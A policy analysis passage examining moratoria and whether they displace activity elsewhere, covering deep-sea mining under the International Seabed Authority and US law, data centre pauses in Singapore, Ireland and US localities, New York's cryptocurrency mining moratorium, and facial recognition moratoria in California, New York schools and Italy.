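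In June 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, used this two-year rule on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which belongs to the Canadian firm The Metals Company. Alam's *Letter dated 30 June 2021 from the President of the Council* (2021) passed Nauru's notice on to the other members. In it, Nauru's president described the code as "nearly complete" and asked for the legal certainty the industry needed. He also argued that nodules could supply metals for clean energy with less harm than mines on land. On Nauru itself, phosphate mining, mostly by colonial powers, left over 80 per cent of the island uninhabitable.

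The notice arrived just as marine scientists were recommending that the move to mining "be paused until sufficient and robust scientific information has been obtained" (quoted in DSM Observer's *A pivotal moment in the history of deep-sea mining*, 2021). Nauru later moved the start of the two years to 9 July 2021.

The period ended on 9 July 2023 with no regulations adopted and no application submitted. Twelve days later the council adopted two decisions. In the first, the International Seabed Authority (2023) repeated that commercial mining "should not be carried out" without regulations. If an application came anyway, the secretary-general would tell council members within three business days, and the council would discuss what the two-year rule meant before the experts finished their review. In the second, the International Seabed Authority (2023) aimed to adopt the regulations during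 its 2025 session. AFP's *Nations aim to ink deep sea mining rules by 2025* (2023) reported that members agreed on this timetable despite conservationists' calls for a moratorium.

The council responded to the deadline by saying that mining should wait and setting a new deadline, but it did not promise to refuse an application. The two-year rule can still be used. GEO365 noted that the Authority would still have to accept a plan from a company eager to go ahead.

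The council missed the 2025 target. It finished its second reading of the draft that July, but IISD's *ISA Council to engage in intersessional work on deep sea mining code* describes the text as still "heavily bracketed", meaning that governments still disagreed about much of the wording. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that the talks will continue into 2027. Five years after Nauru called the code nearly complete, delegates were still discussing how to price environmental damage, share profits, and compensate countries whose mines on land would lose business.

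### Who wants a pause, and until when

By the end of July 2026, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a "precautionary pause", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). That is about a quarter of the Authority's members. Palau, Fiji and Samoa were among the first, in 2022, and Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom have since joined.

These countries want different things. France has called for a ban, and Brazil asked in 2023 for a pause of at least ten years. Most of the others want mining to wait until scientists understand its effects and the Authority has strong rules, but they don't say how much understanding would be enough. Their calls generally don't cover exploration. Germany, for example, supports a pause, but in July 2026 the council extended a German federal agency's contract to explore for nodules.

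In the same month, Vanuatu tried to make the scientific condition more precise. It asked the Authority's assembly, in which every member has a seat, to identify the most important gaps in knowledge and consider how to judge whether evidence was adequate. Delegates distinguished the "best available science", which may be very little, from "sufficient scientific evidence", but reached no consensus. Vanuatu was right to ask how to judge adequacy, a question the biodiversity convention's parties never answered for geoengineering.

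Some of the 46 countries that support a pause give up nothing by doing so, because they sponsor no company that could mine. Germany, France and the United Kingdom all sponsor exploration contracts, so their support is stronger evidence of conviction. China, Russia, India and South Korea also hold contracts and have not joined the call for a pause.

A few governments have stopped mining in their own waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. Norway's parliament voted in January 2024 to open an area of its continental shelf larger than the United Kingdom to mining. That December, the small Socialist Left party made the government cancel the first licensing round in return for supporting its budget. A year later, another budget deal postponed licensing until the end of the parliamentary term in 2029. Norway had been among the countries pressing the Authority to finish its code on time,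 and it paused mining more because its minority government needed votes for the budget than because it had changed its mind. The pause still had real effects. Loke, a Norwegian company that had hoped to mine there, went bankrupt in 2025 after struggling to raise money. Portugal went further that year, with a law that forbids mining in its waters until 2050.

Potential buyers of the metals have made promises too. In 2021 BMW, Volvo, Google and the battery maker Samsung SDI pledged not to use minerals from the deep sea until the risks were understood, and dozens of other companies have followed. These pledges demand little of the companies while no deep-sea metal is on sale. They may still worry investors, but refineries mix metal from many sources, which can make its origin hard to trace, and plenty of buyers have made no promise.

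### The American route

The Metals Company had planned to apply to the Authority in June 2025. In late March, as a council session was ending, it announced that its American subsidiary would apply under the 1980 act instead. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied that any unilateral action "would constitute a violation of international law". On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order for federal agencies to speed up seabed mining in and beyond American waters.

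Countries disagree about whether the United States may do this. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. can mine the deep seabed without ratifying UNCLOS* sets out the American case that a country outside the treaty may mine if it claims no sovereignty and respects other countries' right to do the same. Most of the Authority's members say the common heritage principle now binds everyone.

News reports often run together several kinds of permission, which cover different places and allow different things.

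| Permission | Where it applies | What it allows | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority exploration contract | International seabed | Surveys and tests | 31 issued by July |
| Authority approval to exploit | International seabed | Commercial mining | None, because the regulations are unfinished |
| NOAA exploration licence | International seabed, under US law | Surveys and tests | Decision on The Metals Company pending |
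| NOAA commercial recovery permit | International seabed, under US law | Commercial mining | None issued; decision on The Metals Company pending |
| US offshore mineral lease | Seabed under US control | Exploration first, and mining only after further approval | First leases awarded in November |

By July 2026 NOAA had received five applications under the 1980 act, which go through several stages. In June, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reported that a second company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., had received a finding of "substantial compliance", meaning roughly that its paperwork was good enough to go forward. NOAA later certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, which brings a licence closer but does not grant one.

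Two conservation groups sued over that certification on 30 September. According to the plaintiffs' account, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), NOAA broke the act's rules on public participation by withholding the studies and other documents behind its decision. If the groups win this procedural challenge, NOAA might have to publish the documents and repeat the step, which would delay the company without ruling out a mine.

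NOAA meanwhile continued to work towards issuing permits. In September, *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits* (Edstrom, 2026) reported that the government planned to start issuing them within months. On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and recovery permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13 per cent that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Some legal writing has been premature. Mathlouthi (2026), for instance, states that the United States "has begun to license" commercial recovery in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, though the company was still waiting for its permit weeks later.

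The leases come from a different law and agency, the Interior Department, and cover seabed that the United States controls. The first sale, on 19 November, covered an area off American Samoa. A judge had just thrown out the federal fisheries agency's approval of the sale (The Northern Miner, 2026, *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific*), but the auction went ahead. The winning bid was $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). American Samoa's governor declared a moratorium on seabed mining in 2024, but the federal government controls the seabed more than three miles from shore. The federal government plans another auction near the Northern Mariana Islands (Tomesco, 2026, *US opens vast Pacific seabed to mining*).

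None of this is commercial mining yet. The closest to it in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone was a 2022 test in which The Metals Company's contractor collected about 3,000 tonnes of nodules under NORI's exploration contract with the Authority.

### The Authority's answer

The Metals Company's subsidiaries NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML) kept their exploration contracts with the Authority when the company applied to the US government. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the American applications cover many of the same areas as those contracts. Greenpeace argues that the subsidiaries used the contracts to collect the data that supports the applications. The applications also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for its own future mining arm, which is meant to let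 poorer countries share in the industry.

This is an unusual form of displacement, in which the same company would mine the same nodules with the same ship under a different regulator.

In July 2025 the council asked its experts to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations. Mondaq's *Deep sea mining in 2026*, a law firm's review, says the company's American plans largely prompted the inquiry. In January 2026 the secretary-general wrote to all 21 contractors to ask about possible breaches. Every contractor reported none, and two added that they considered the request unlawful.

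At the end of May, NORI and TOML took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, and asked for the inquiry to be suspended. These were the first contested cases the chamber had heard, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July the chamber ordered the Authority to explain to the two companies how the inquiry had come about, and told both sides not to make the dispute worse. It has not yet decided whether the inquiry is lawful, or whether a company may hold a contract with the Authority while seeking an American permit.

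The council was meeting when the orders arrived, and two days later it considered whether to extend NORI's exploration contract. Greenpeace warned that imposing no consequences would look like permission for others to do the same. The council granted the extension, though France, Germany and others insisted that this did not prejudge the inquiry. The council then gave its experts until the end of the July 2027 session to provide the information the chamber had asked for.

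The assembly discussed asking the chamber for a general opinion on mining outside the treaty. Nearly everyone agreed the situation was serious, but members could not agree whether to ask, or what to ask, and postponed the matter until 2027. The American representative said that no application had been approved and that the notices NOAA had published did not show how the agency would decide.

The Authority may have been right to move carefully, because it could have lost the case if it had punished a contractor before a fair hearing. But in the summer of 2026, a company considering the American route would have seen that The Metals Company had so far lost nothing by taking it.

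### Has the wait been useful?

Supporters of a pause say it has kept miners off the international seabed while scientists learned more about the area. The Authority's lack of a mining code has certainly been an obstacle. With a code in place, The Metals Company would probably have applied to mine by now, although it might still have lacked the money to build anything.

The claim about science is also partly true. Exploration contractors have to study the life in their areas, and European governments have paid for independent research on mining's effects. Biologists funded by The Metals Company found about a third fewer animals, and about a third fewer species, in the tracks left by the 2022 test. Researchers returning to the site of a much older test found that some marks and losses remained after more than forty years. Regulators writing a code in 2011 had much less evidence.

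However, much of this research depends on somebody expecting to mine. In July 2026 the head of the Authority's expert commission reported that many contractors were slowing their exploration and spending significantly less than planned. The contractors blamed the lack of mining regulations. They have an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, because a company will not keep paying for surveys of a site it may never be allowed to use. A long pause would need public money to replace the contractors' spending, and advocates rarely say who would provide it.

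### Did delay drive the company out?

The Metals Company says the Authority left it no choice. The company had spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars preparing, while the Authority repeatedly missed deadlines and, in the company's view, some governments deliberately caused delays. Other supporters of mining go further and blame the campaign for a pause, which they think has pushed the industry towards a regulator less concerned about environmental harm.

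The timing gives this some support. The company made its announcement three months before the company had planned to apply, when the council was clearly about to miss its 2025 target. The company was also running out of money, with about $3.5 million in cash at the end of 2024, so it couldn't wait for another round of negotiations.

But the Authority had missed its two-year deadline in July 2023, and the company could have asked Nauru to sponsor an application at any time after that. It did not, perhaps because its environmental studies were unfinished and investors would have disliked a permit that half the council disputed. The American route had been open since 1980, but the company took it only after the government in Washington changed in early 2025. It announced the move two months after President Trump took office, and the executive order followed within four weeks.

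The order's aims also suggest that delay was not the main cause. The order is meant to secure supplies of critical minerals and reduce dependence on rival countries, above all China, and a finished code would have done little for either aim. The administration is also selling leases off American Samoa, where the Authority's delays are irrelevant. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. had no contract with the Authority to give up. Given its strong interest in seabed minerals, the administration would very likely have revived the 1980 act even if the Authority had adopted its code on time.

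The company made its move after metal prices had fallen. Nickel averaged about $25,000 a tonne in 2022 but was at about $16,000 by March 2025, after Indonesia had greatly expanded its production, and cobalt had fallen even further from its peak. High prices therefore do not explain the move, but low prices may have made Washington more attractive, because a company whose mine looks unprofitable has more need of a government that wants the metal for strategic reasons.

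The Metals Company most likely left the Authority because of the delay and because American policy offered an alternative. If the Authority had finished its mining code and its council had been willing to approve mining, the company might have stayed, but other firms would probably still have applied to NOAA.

It is even less clear that calls for a pause caused the delay. The council had been working on the regulations for over a decade before the first governments asked for a pause in 2022. Many of the unsettled questions are about money, and countries that want mining disagree about those too. Governments that support a pause have probably slowed the talks by insisting on stricter environmental rules, but they also help draft the regulations, and no public record shows how much sooner the regulations would have been ready without them.

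Supporters of a pause should worry that, with the code unfinished and no international mining rules in force, there is much less to compare an American permit with. Under the law of the sea, national rules on seabed pollution should be at least as effective as the international ones. Mathlouthi argues that the United States still has to prevent serious pollution and assess the effects of mining, even though it never joined the treaty, because these duties are part of customary law. The London Convention, which helped to fill the gap on ocean fertilisation, does not cover waste from seabed mining because its drafters assumed a seabed regime would deal with it.

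Even with an American permit, the company would need help from businesses in countries that belong to the Authority. It has planned to process its first nodules at a smelter in Japan, and the ship that collected the nodules in 2022 belongs to Allseas, a Swiss-based firm. Under the treaty, members must not recognise mining rights obtained outside it, and campaigners want governments to forbid their companies from taking part. Allseas may face more pressure than the Japanese smelter because Switzerland supports a pause and Japan does not.

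## Do data centres and cryptocurrency mines move when one place stops them?

The Metals Company could not move its nodules, so it looked for another regulator. Data centre companies have more freedom because they can build almost anywhere with land, electricity and a fast connection to their customers. Cryptocurrency miners have even more, since a basic internet connection is enough for them. If moratoria push activities elsewhere, the evidence should be easiest to find in these two industries, where activity can be measured in megawatts and computing power.

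### Singapore's quiet pause

Singapore has little land and imports almost all its fuel, but by 2020 data centres were using about 7 per cent of its electricity. Their growth had alarmed the government, as the Ministry of Trade and Industry explained to a member of parliament in its *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). In five years the government had approved 14 data centres on state industrial land, with room for computers drawing 768 megawatts (MW), compared with 12 data centres and 307 MW in the previous five years.

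The government told the industry in 2019 that it was pausing new data centres, but did not announce this publicly. DCD's *After the moratorium* (2022), a trade magazine article, calls the moratorium "implicit" and says officials confirmed it only at the end of 2020, in a terse statement to a newspaper. The government needed no new law because the state owns most industrial land. It stopped releasing land for data centres and stopped companies from developing new ones on state land they already held. This worked much like a funding pause, except that the government withheld land instead of money.

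The pause had no published end date and did not apply to projects already approved. Facebook, for example, had announced a 150 MW data centre in September 2018 and continued to build it. DCD suspects Facebook announced it early to get it started before the pause.

In January 2022 the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) said the review was complete and that Singapore would be "more selective" from then on. In July the government invited companies to compete for a small amount of new capacity. *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022), from the digital infrastructure regulator IMDA, lists the main conditions. Each data centre had to achieve a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower, meaning that its total electricity use over a year could be at most 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. Applicants also needed the top grade of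 Singapore's green building certificate, a plan to cut carbon emissions, and a description of what they would contribute to the economy.

The government received more than 20 proposals and in July 2023 provisionally awarded about 80 MW to four of them (Singapore Economic Development Board, *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre*, 2023). In 2024 it promised at least 300 MW more. The terms of the second competition tightened the limit on power usage effectiveness to 1.25 and required at least half the electricity to come from approved green sources (Singapore Economic Development Board, *Launch of Second Data Centre*, 2025). In August 2026 four companies provisionally received 50 MW each (Singapore Economic Development Board, *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre*, 2026).

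The pause therefore led to a governance framework that officials have used to turn down most applicants. Officials have allotted about 280 MW through the two competitions in the four and a half years since the pause ended, or roughly 60 MW a year, compared with about 150 MW a year before it began.

It is less clear that the government needed three years to get there. In 2024 a member of parliament asked what advances in efficient cooling Singapore had made during the pause. The Ministry of Communications and Information replied that officials had consulted the industry extensively (*MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency*, 2024). The rest of its reply mostly listed things that came after the pause, such as the competition itself and a standard for running data centres at higher temperatures.

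### What happened across the water

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had almost no data centres in 2019. *What is propelling Malaysia's data centre boom?*, by the law firm White & Case, puts the average growth in Johor's working capacity at 145 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024. *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025), by the market research firm DC Byte, counts 397 MW in January 2025, which at that growth rate implies about 5 MW in 2019. *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*, Lim's investigation of the region's data centres, gives DC Byte's figures for 2021 and the end of 2025.

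| Date | Running in Johor (MW) | Running, under construction or planned (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, as the pause began | about 5 | about 16 |
| 2021, the last full year of the pause | 10 | – |
| January 2025 | 397 | 3,782 |
| July 2025 | 487 | 5,775 |
| End of 2025 | over 900 | – |

The planned figures are uncertain because DC Byte includes projects that still lack something they need, such as land, power or permits. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* reports that in December 2024 Malaysian data centres had contracts for up to 5,900 MW of electricity but were using 405 MW.

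Very little of Johor's working capacity opened during the pause. The pause could still be a cause, since a data centre takes a year or more to plan and build, but that delay also leaves time for other causes.

The best evidence of displacement comes from a single company, Bridge Data Centres. It told DCD in 2019 that it planned to expand in Singapore. The pause stopped it, so it sped up its expansion in Malaysia and in late 2021 announced a 100 MW campus in Johor. By early 2024 it ran 69 per cent of Johor's working capacity, according to DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024).

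### How much of the growth the pause explains

Some accounts attribute nearly all of Johor's data centre investment to the moratorium. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, describes Johor as the moratorium's "overwhelming, US$35 billion" beneficiary, a figure that seems to include all the investment.

A rough calculation suggests a smaller share. If Singapore had continued to approve about 150 MW a year, three more years would have produced about 460 MW. That is half of what Johor had running at the end of 2025, and less than a tenth of what developers had planned there by July 2025. But Singapore kept restricting capacity after the pause ended, and by the end of 2025 the shortfall against its old pace had reached about 900 MW, roughly as much as Johor had running. Not all of that would have gone to Johor, and the old pace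 is only a guide because demand was rising. Still, the strict rules that followed the pause may well have sent more data centres to Johor than the pause did.

Companies also had other reasons to build in Johor. Lim reports that electricity there costs about half as much as in Singapore, land is much cheaper, and the state offered generous tax exemptions. In 2023 Malaysia's power company created a fast track for connecting data centres. Many of Johor's new campuses are designed for 200 to 300 MW each, more than Singapore has allotted in either of its competitions. A company that wanted a site that large would probably have left Singapore even without a pause.

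The pause pushed companies out of Singapore, but these local conditions strongly influenced where they went, as the Indonesian island of Batam shows. Batam is a short ferry ride from Singapore and has a special economic zone, and Singapore promoted it alongside Johor as an alternative. But DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) found only 8 MW running there in July 2025, when Johor had 487 MW. An operator that had bought land in both places during the pause told Lim that it built in Johor first because approvals came faster there.

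The AI boom explains much of the later planning but less of what is already running. Developers' plans for Johor more than tripled between early 2024 and July 2025, two to three years after the pause ended. But according to Lim, most of the capacity companies have committed to in Johor is for storage and social media, and the largest customer of the Chinese operators there is ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Chinese technology companies had been expanding into Southeast Asia since the trade war with the United States began in 2018.

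The pause probably brought Johor's boom forward by a few years and determined which companies arrived first. Singapore's continuing limits and Johor's cheap land and power would have produced much of the boom anyway.

Displacement undercut one of the pause's aims. Singapore wanted to limit data centres partly to meet its climate commitments, but Malaysia burns much more coal for electricity, so a data centre that moved across the strait to Johor probably caused higher emissions. It also added to the demand for water in a state with frequent supply problems. In February 2026 residents of Gelang Patah, in southern Johor, held what were reportedly Malaysia's first protests against a data centre. Johor had already banned the two types that use the most water, and Malaysia's prime minister then announced a stop to new applications for data centres unrelated to AI. A property analyst told Reuters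 that investors were now asking about Thailand.

### New York's moratorium on cryptocurrency mining

New York's moratorium was public and had a fixed end date, but it covered much less. Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies use a system called proof of work, in which computers race to solve a puzzle and the winner earns new coins. The puzzle gets harder as miners add computing power, so mining uses enormous amounts of electricity. Some companies had bought old power plants in New York and were burning gas to run their mining computers.

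The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2021) took effect on 22 November 2022. For two years, it barred the state's environment department from issuing new air permits to plants that burn fossil fuel and supply electricity directly to proof-of-work cryptocurrency mines. It also barred permit renewals that would let such a mine use more electricity. It did not affect mines that bought their power from the grid, and it applied only to applications filed after it took effect.

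The department had one year to publish a final study of the industry's effects. That year had to include 120 days for comments and hearings in eight regions, which left about eight months for the research. The department missed the deadline, and there was still no draft when the moratorium expired in November 2024.

The draft appeared in May 2025. Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) explains that the department identified 11 mining operations but could not tell how much electricity they used, because miners do not have to report it. It therefore assumed that all of them used proof of work and ran at full capacity, and estimated that they emitted three million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The draft's policy options ranged from making miners disclose their energy sources to banning them. In October 2025 environmental groups were still urging the department to finish the draft (Reinvent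 Albany, 2025).

Unlike the gain-of-function funding pause, the moratorium lapsed on a fixed date, whether or not officials had finished their work. In 2025 the sponsor of the original law tried to change this with a bill, *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law*, that would have extended the moratorium until a year after the study was complete, which risked making it permanent. The bill does not appear to have passed.

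The moratorium also did little about existing plants. Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024), a statement from an environmental law group that wanted tighter rules, describes a gas plant in North Tonawanda that used to run at no more than 4 per cent of its annual capacity. Digihost, a mining company, bought the plant and began running it around the clock in early 2023, a few months into the moratorium. The city responded with its own two-year moratorium in July 2024.

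In June 2022, before the moratorium began, the state refused to renew the air permit for Greenidge, the best-known mine, on Seneca Lake, because of its climate law. Greenidge kept operating while it fought the decision. A 2024 ruling cited both the moratorium and the study as support for refusing the permit (Earthjustice, *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation's Air Permit*). But in November 2025, a year after the moratorium expired, the state settled and allowed the plant to run for at least five more years (French and Zhang, *Hochul administration approves permit deal for gas-powered cryptocurrency miner*, 2025). In return, Greenidge has to cut its actual emissions by 25 per cent, and its permitted emissions will fall by 44 per cent by 2030 (Rochester Beacon, *DEC signs agreement with Greenidge, ends legal battle*, 2025).

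### Whether the miners left

Some mining investment went elsewhere before New York's moratorium began. Foundry, a large mining company, spent $400 million in the United States in 2021, but only a tenth of it in New York. Its policy director blamed political uncertainty and "the possibility of a moratorium" (Advisor Perspectives, *America's Bitcoin Miners See Georgia as the New U.S. Hot Spot*, 2022). Foundry had an interest in saying this because legislators were still debating the bill. Georgia and Texas also offered cheap power and were more welcoming to miners.

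There is little sign that miners left New York in large numbers after the moratorium began. Today in the Markets reported figures from Foundry's network of miners that put New York's share of American bitcoin mining at 9.5 per cent in December 2021. By July 2023, eight months into the moratorium, it was a little under 9 per cent. Over the same period, the computing power devoted to bitcoin worldwide more than doubled. If the American total grew at a similar rate, mining in New York would have shrunk only if the state's share had fallen below about 4 per cent. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining electricity update new data* also warns against reading too much into a falling share.

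These numbers suggest that most of New York's miners stayed. The moratorium gave them no reason to leave, because it let existing mines continue and still allowed new ones that used power from the grid. The numbers don't show that the miners used twice as much energy, because they measure computing power, and newer machines do more with the same electricity.

A much broader ban did move the industry. In 2021 China, then the largest bitcoin mining country, banned mining altogether. The computing power used for bitcoin mining worldwide fell by about half within weeks, then recovered by the end of the year as miners shipped their machines abroad. The American share roughly doubled between April and August, to about 35 per cent. Some mining continued secretly in China.

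Bitcoin is an extreme case because its software releases new coins at a nearly fixed rate. When some miners stop, the puzzle becomes easier and the rest earn more, so every closure gives miners elsewhere a reason to expand. The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, raised this kind of objection in *S.6486-D (Parker) / A.7389-C (Kelles)*, a memo against the bill. It pointed out that the law would not limit mining nationally or worldwide. That was a good argument about global emissions but a weaker one about noise in North Tonawanda or the water in Seneca Lake, because a mine in Texas does not affect either.

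### Dublin's closed grid

Ireland stopped new data centres around Dublin without the government declaring a moratorium. In November 2021 the energy regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to consider whether an applicant's area had enough electricity and whether the data centre could generate its own. EirGrid then indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centres in the Dublin area until about 2028.

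The stop applied to new connection agreements, but many companies already had agreements that left them room to grow. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity therefore kept rising, from 14 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024. Some companies without agreements applied to connect to the gas network so that they could generate their own power, switching legal routes as The Metals Company did. Others proposed sites in the west of Ireland. There is no good count of how many went abroad, and several of the obvious alternatives, including Amsterdam and Frankfurt, had restrictions or crowded grids of their own.

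In December 2025 the regulator replaced the stop with a national policy. A large new data centre must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its demand and also supply the electricity market. After a six-year transition, it must cover at least 80 per cent of its annual electricity use with new renewable electricity from Ireland. The grid operator still considers location, so an application in a crowded part of Dublin may still fail. Like Singapore, Ireland replaced its stop with strict conditions, but this took four years, and the policy doesn't guarantee a connection before the new power lines are ready.

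### American towns, states and Congress

American moratoria are much smaller and far more numerous, with more than 200 by April 2026. Most last six months to a year, though local governments often extend them, and a few run for two years.

About 90 of them had ended, changed or been extended by that April, but there seems to be no reliable tally of what replaced them. Councils that have finished their work have usually allowed data centres only on industrial land, with limits on noise and water use and a minimum distance from houses. Dryden's apparent ban was an exception. Earlier, in March 2018, Plattsburgh, in northern New York, adopted an 18-month moratorium on cryptocurrency mines after miners had used up its allotment of cheap hydroelectric power and pushed up residents' bills. It lifted the moratorium early, in February 2019, once it had rules on heat, noise and fire safety and the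 state had approved an electricity tariff that made miners pay for the extra power.

Data centres and cryptocurrency mines should often move when one place stops them, because a nearby county may want the tax revenue. But the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and developers rarely explain why they chose a site. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, declined to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer kept the same site, outside the city limits, and redesigned the project to use air cooling, so the refusal apparently saved a lot of water but did not stop the data centre.

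A statewide moratorium can stop developers from moving a project to another county in the state, which is one argument for acting at that level. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centres in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill. New York's statewide moratorium took effect, but developers can still build in Pennsylvania or stay below the 50 MW threshold. It is too early to know how many will do either.

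Only a national moratorium would stop developers from moving to another state. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one, which would halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment. To limit displacement abroad, the bill would also restrict exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections. Neither chamber had passed it by early December 2026, and it will die when the current Congress ends in January unless both pass it first.

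## What happened when facial recognition moratoria expired?

New York's cryptocurrency moratorium ran out before officials had drafted the study it required. Legislators who suspended facial recognition, which identifies people by comparing their faces with stored photographs, also had to settle what would happen if the end date arrived without a decision. In California, police could use the technology on their body cameras again, while in New York, schools still could not use it until an official ruled on it. Italy's parliament has extended its moratorium twice, the second time apparently two months after it had expired.

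### California's three years

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019) took effect on 1 January 2020. For three years it barred police from using facial recognition, or any other surveillance that identifies people by their physical features, on cameras that officers wore or carried, or on footage from those cameras. Anyone could ask a court to stop a violation. But as ACLU California Action's *SB 1038 FAQ* (2022) points out, the ban applied only to officers' cameras, so detectives could still run a facial recognition search on a picture from a shop's security camera.

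The original bill had no end date. According to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), which campaigns for limits on federal power, the state senate amended it twice to make it temporary. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald editorial *Police body cams should not be tools of surveillance* (2022) attributes the time limit entirely to pressure from police agencies. The digital rights group EFF gives the senate vote as 22 to 15. A bill needs votes from 21 of the 40 senators, so this one passed with one vote to spare, and it may well not have passed without the end date.

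The law did not require a study or a recommendation from any official. As the end date approached, legislators therefore had no new official evidence and largely repeated the arguments from 2019.

In February 2022 Senator Steven Bradford introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1038* (2022) to extend the restriction indefinitely. The bill history in FastDemocracy's *SB 1038* (2022) shows that on 26 May, 19 senators voted for it and 9 against, leaving it two votes short of the 21 it needed. Later that day the senate voted 38 to 0 to let Bradford try again, so at least ten senators who took part in that vote had not voted on the bill itself. The senate did not vote on the bill again, and it went to the inactive file the next day. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald credits police lobbying with the result. If so, the police were able to defeat the bill without persuading a majority to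 oppose it, because enough senators did not vote.

A second attempt, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2023), came after the law had expired and would have restored the restriction until 2027. It passed the assembly, and a senate committee approved it by 4 votes to 1 in June 2023 (Tenth Amendment Center (2023)). In September Senator Steve Glazer had it moved to the inactive file, where it died without a full senate vote, probably because it again lacked the votes.

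The moratorium therefore lapsed. Since January 2023 no state law has specifically restricted facial recognition on police body cameras, although some cities, including San Francisco and Oakland, have their own bans.

It is less clear how much the moratorium prevented. Legislators who wanted to revive it acknowledged in their bill's findings that Axon, the leading maker of body cameras, had rejected the use of facial recognition in them (California Legislature (2023)). So for most of those three years, the law banned something few police departments could easily have bought. San Diego was the exception. Police there had used phones and tablets to photograph people on the street and compare them with mugshots, making more than 65,000 scans between 2016 and 2018. The Tenth Amendment Center (2022) credits the law with closing that programme, which ended just before the moratorium began.

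The lapse may matter more now than it did in 2023. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that check faces against a watch list. Three years earlier, state law would have barred a California police department from doing the same.

### New York's study

In January 2020 the school district of Lockport, near Buffalo, switched on a facial recognition system that had cost about $1.4 million. It was meant to alert staff when someone on a list of banned people entered a school. State education officials had let the district proceed provided it put no students on the list. Parents sued, and the legislature intervened that year.

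From 22 December 2020, public, private and charter schools could not use biometric technology, including fingerprint readers, except to identify staff who had consented or where education law required it. The lawyers Moreira and Fallon explain in *Update on the Commissioner of Education's Determination* that the ban could not end before 1 July 2022 or before the state's education commissioner authorised the technology. The state's technology office first had to report on the risks and benefits.

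The office published its report in August 2023, more than a year after the earliest possible end date. The moratorium stayed in force during the delay because schools still needed the commissioner's permission. The office concluded that the risks to privacy and civil rights outweighed the potential security gains (Newsday (2023)). The software was more likely to misidentify women, children and people of colour. It would also have missed most school shooters, since about 70 per cent of those between 1980 and 2019 were current students, whom a school would have had no reason to put on a watch list. The office was much less worried about fingerprint readers, which a school might use for lunch payments.

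The commissioner, Betty Rosa, adopted the same distinction a few weeks later. On 27 September she banned schools from buying or using facial recognition and, according to StateScoop's *New York bans facial recognition tech in schools*, ordered them to stop using products they already had. Her order let each school decide about other biometric technology after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views (New York State Education Department, 2023). The Security Industry Association, the industry's trade group, emphasized this second part of the decision in its headline, *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023).

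The study probably influenced this decision. The education department had allowed Lockport's system before the moratorium and prohibited it afterwards, and Rosa distinguished between the technologies much as the report had. But she also put the burden of proof on supporters of facial recognition. She wrote that the concerns about it were "not outweighed by the claimed benefits", so uncertain evidence counted against it. If she had instead required opponents to show that the concerns outweighed the benefits, the same report might have led to a trial in a few schools.

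### Italy's extensions

In December 2021, Italy's parliament suspended facial recognition cameras in public places until a law regulated them or until the end of 2023, whichever came first. Parliament later extended the deadline to the end of 2025, and then to the end of 2027.

The moratorium restricts businesses much more than the state. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition that wants a complete ban, explains that a cinema or supermarket may not install a facial recognition system. Police may use one to prevent or prosecute crimes if the Garante, the national data protection authority, gives a favourable opinion. Courts and prosecutors do not need that opinion.

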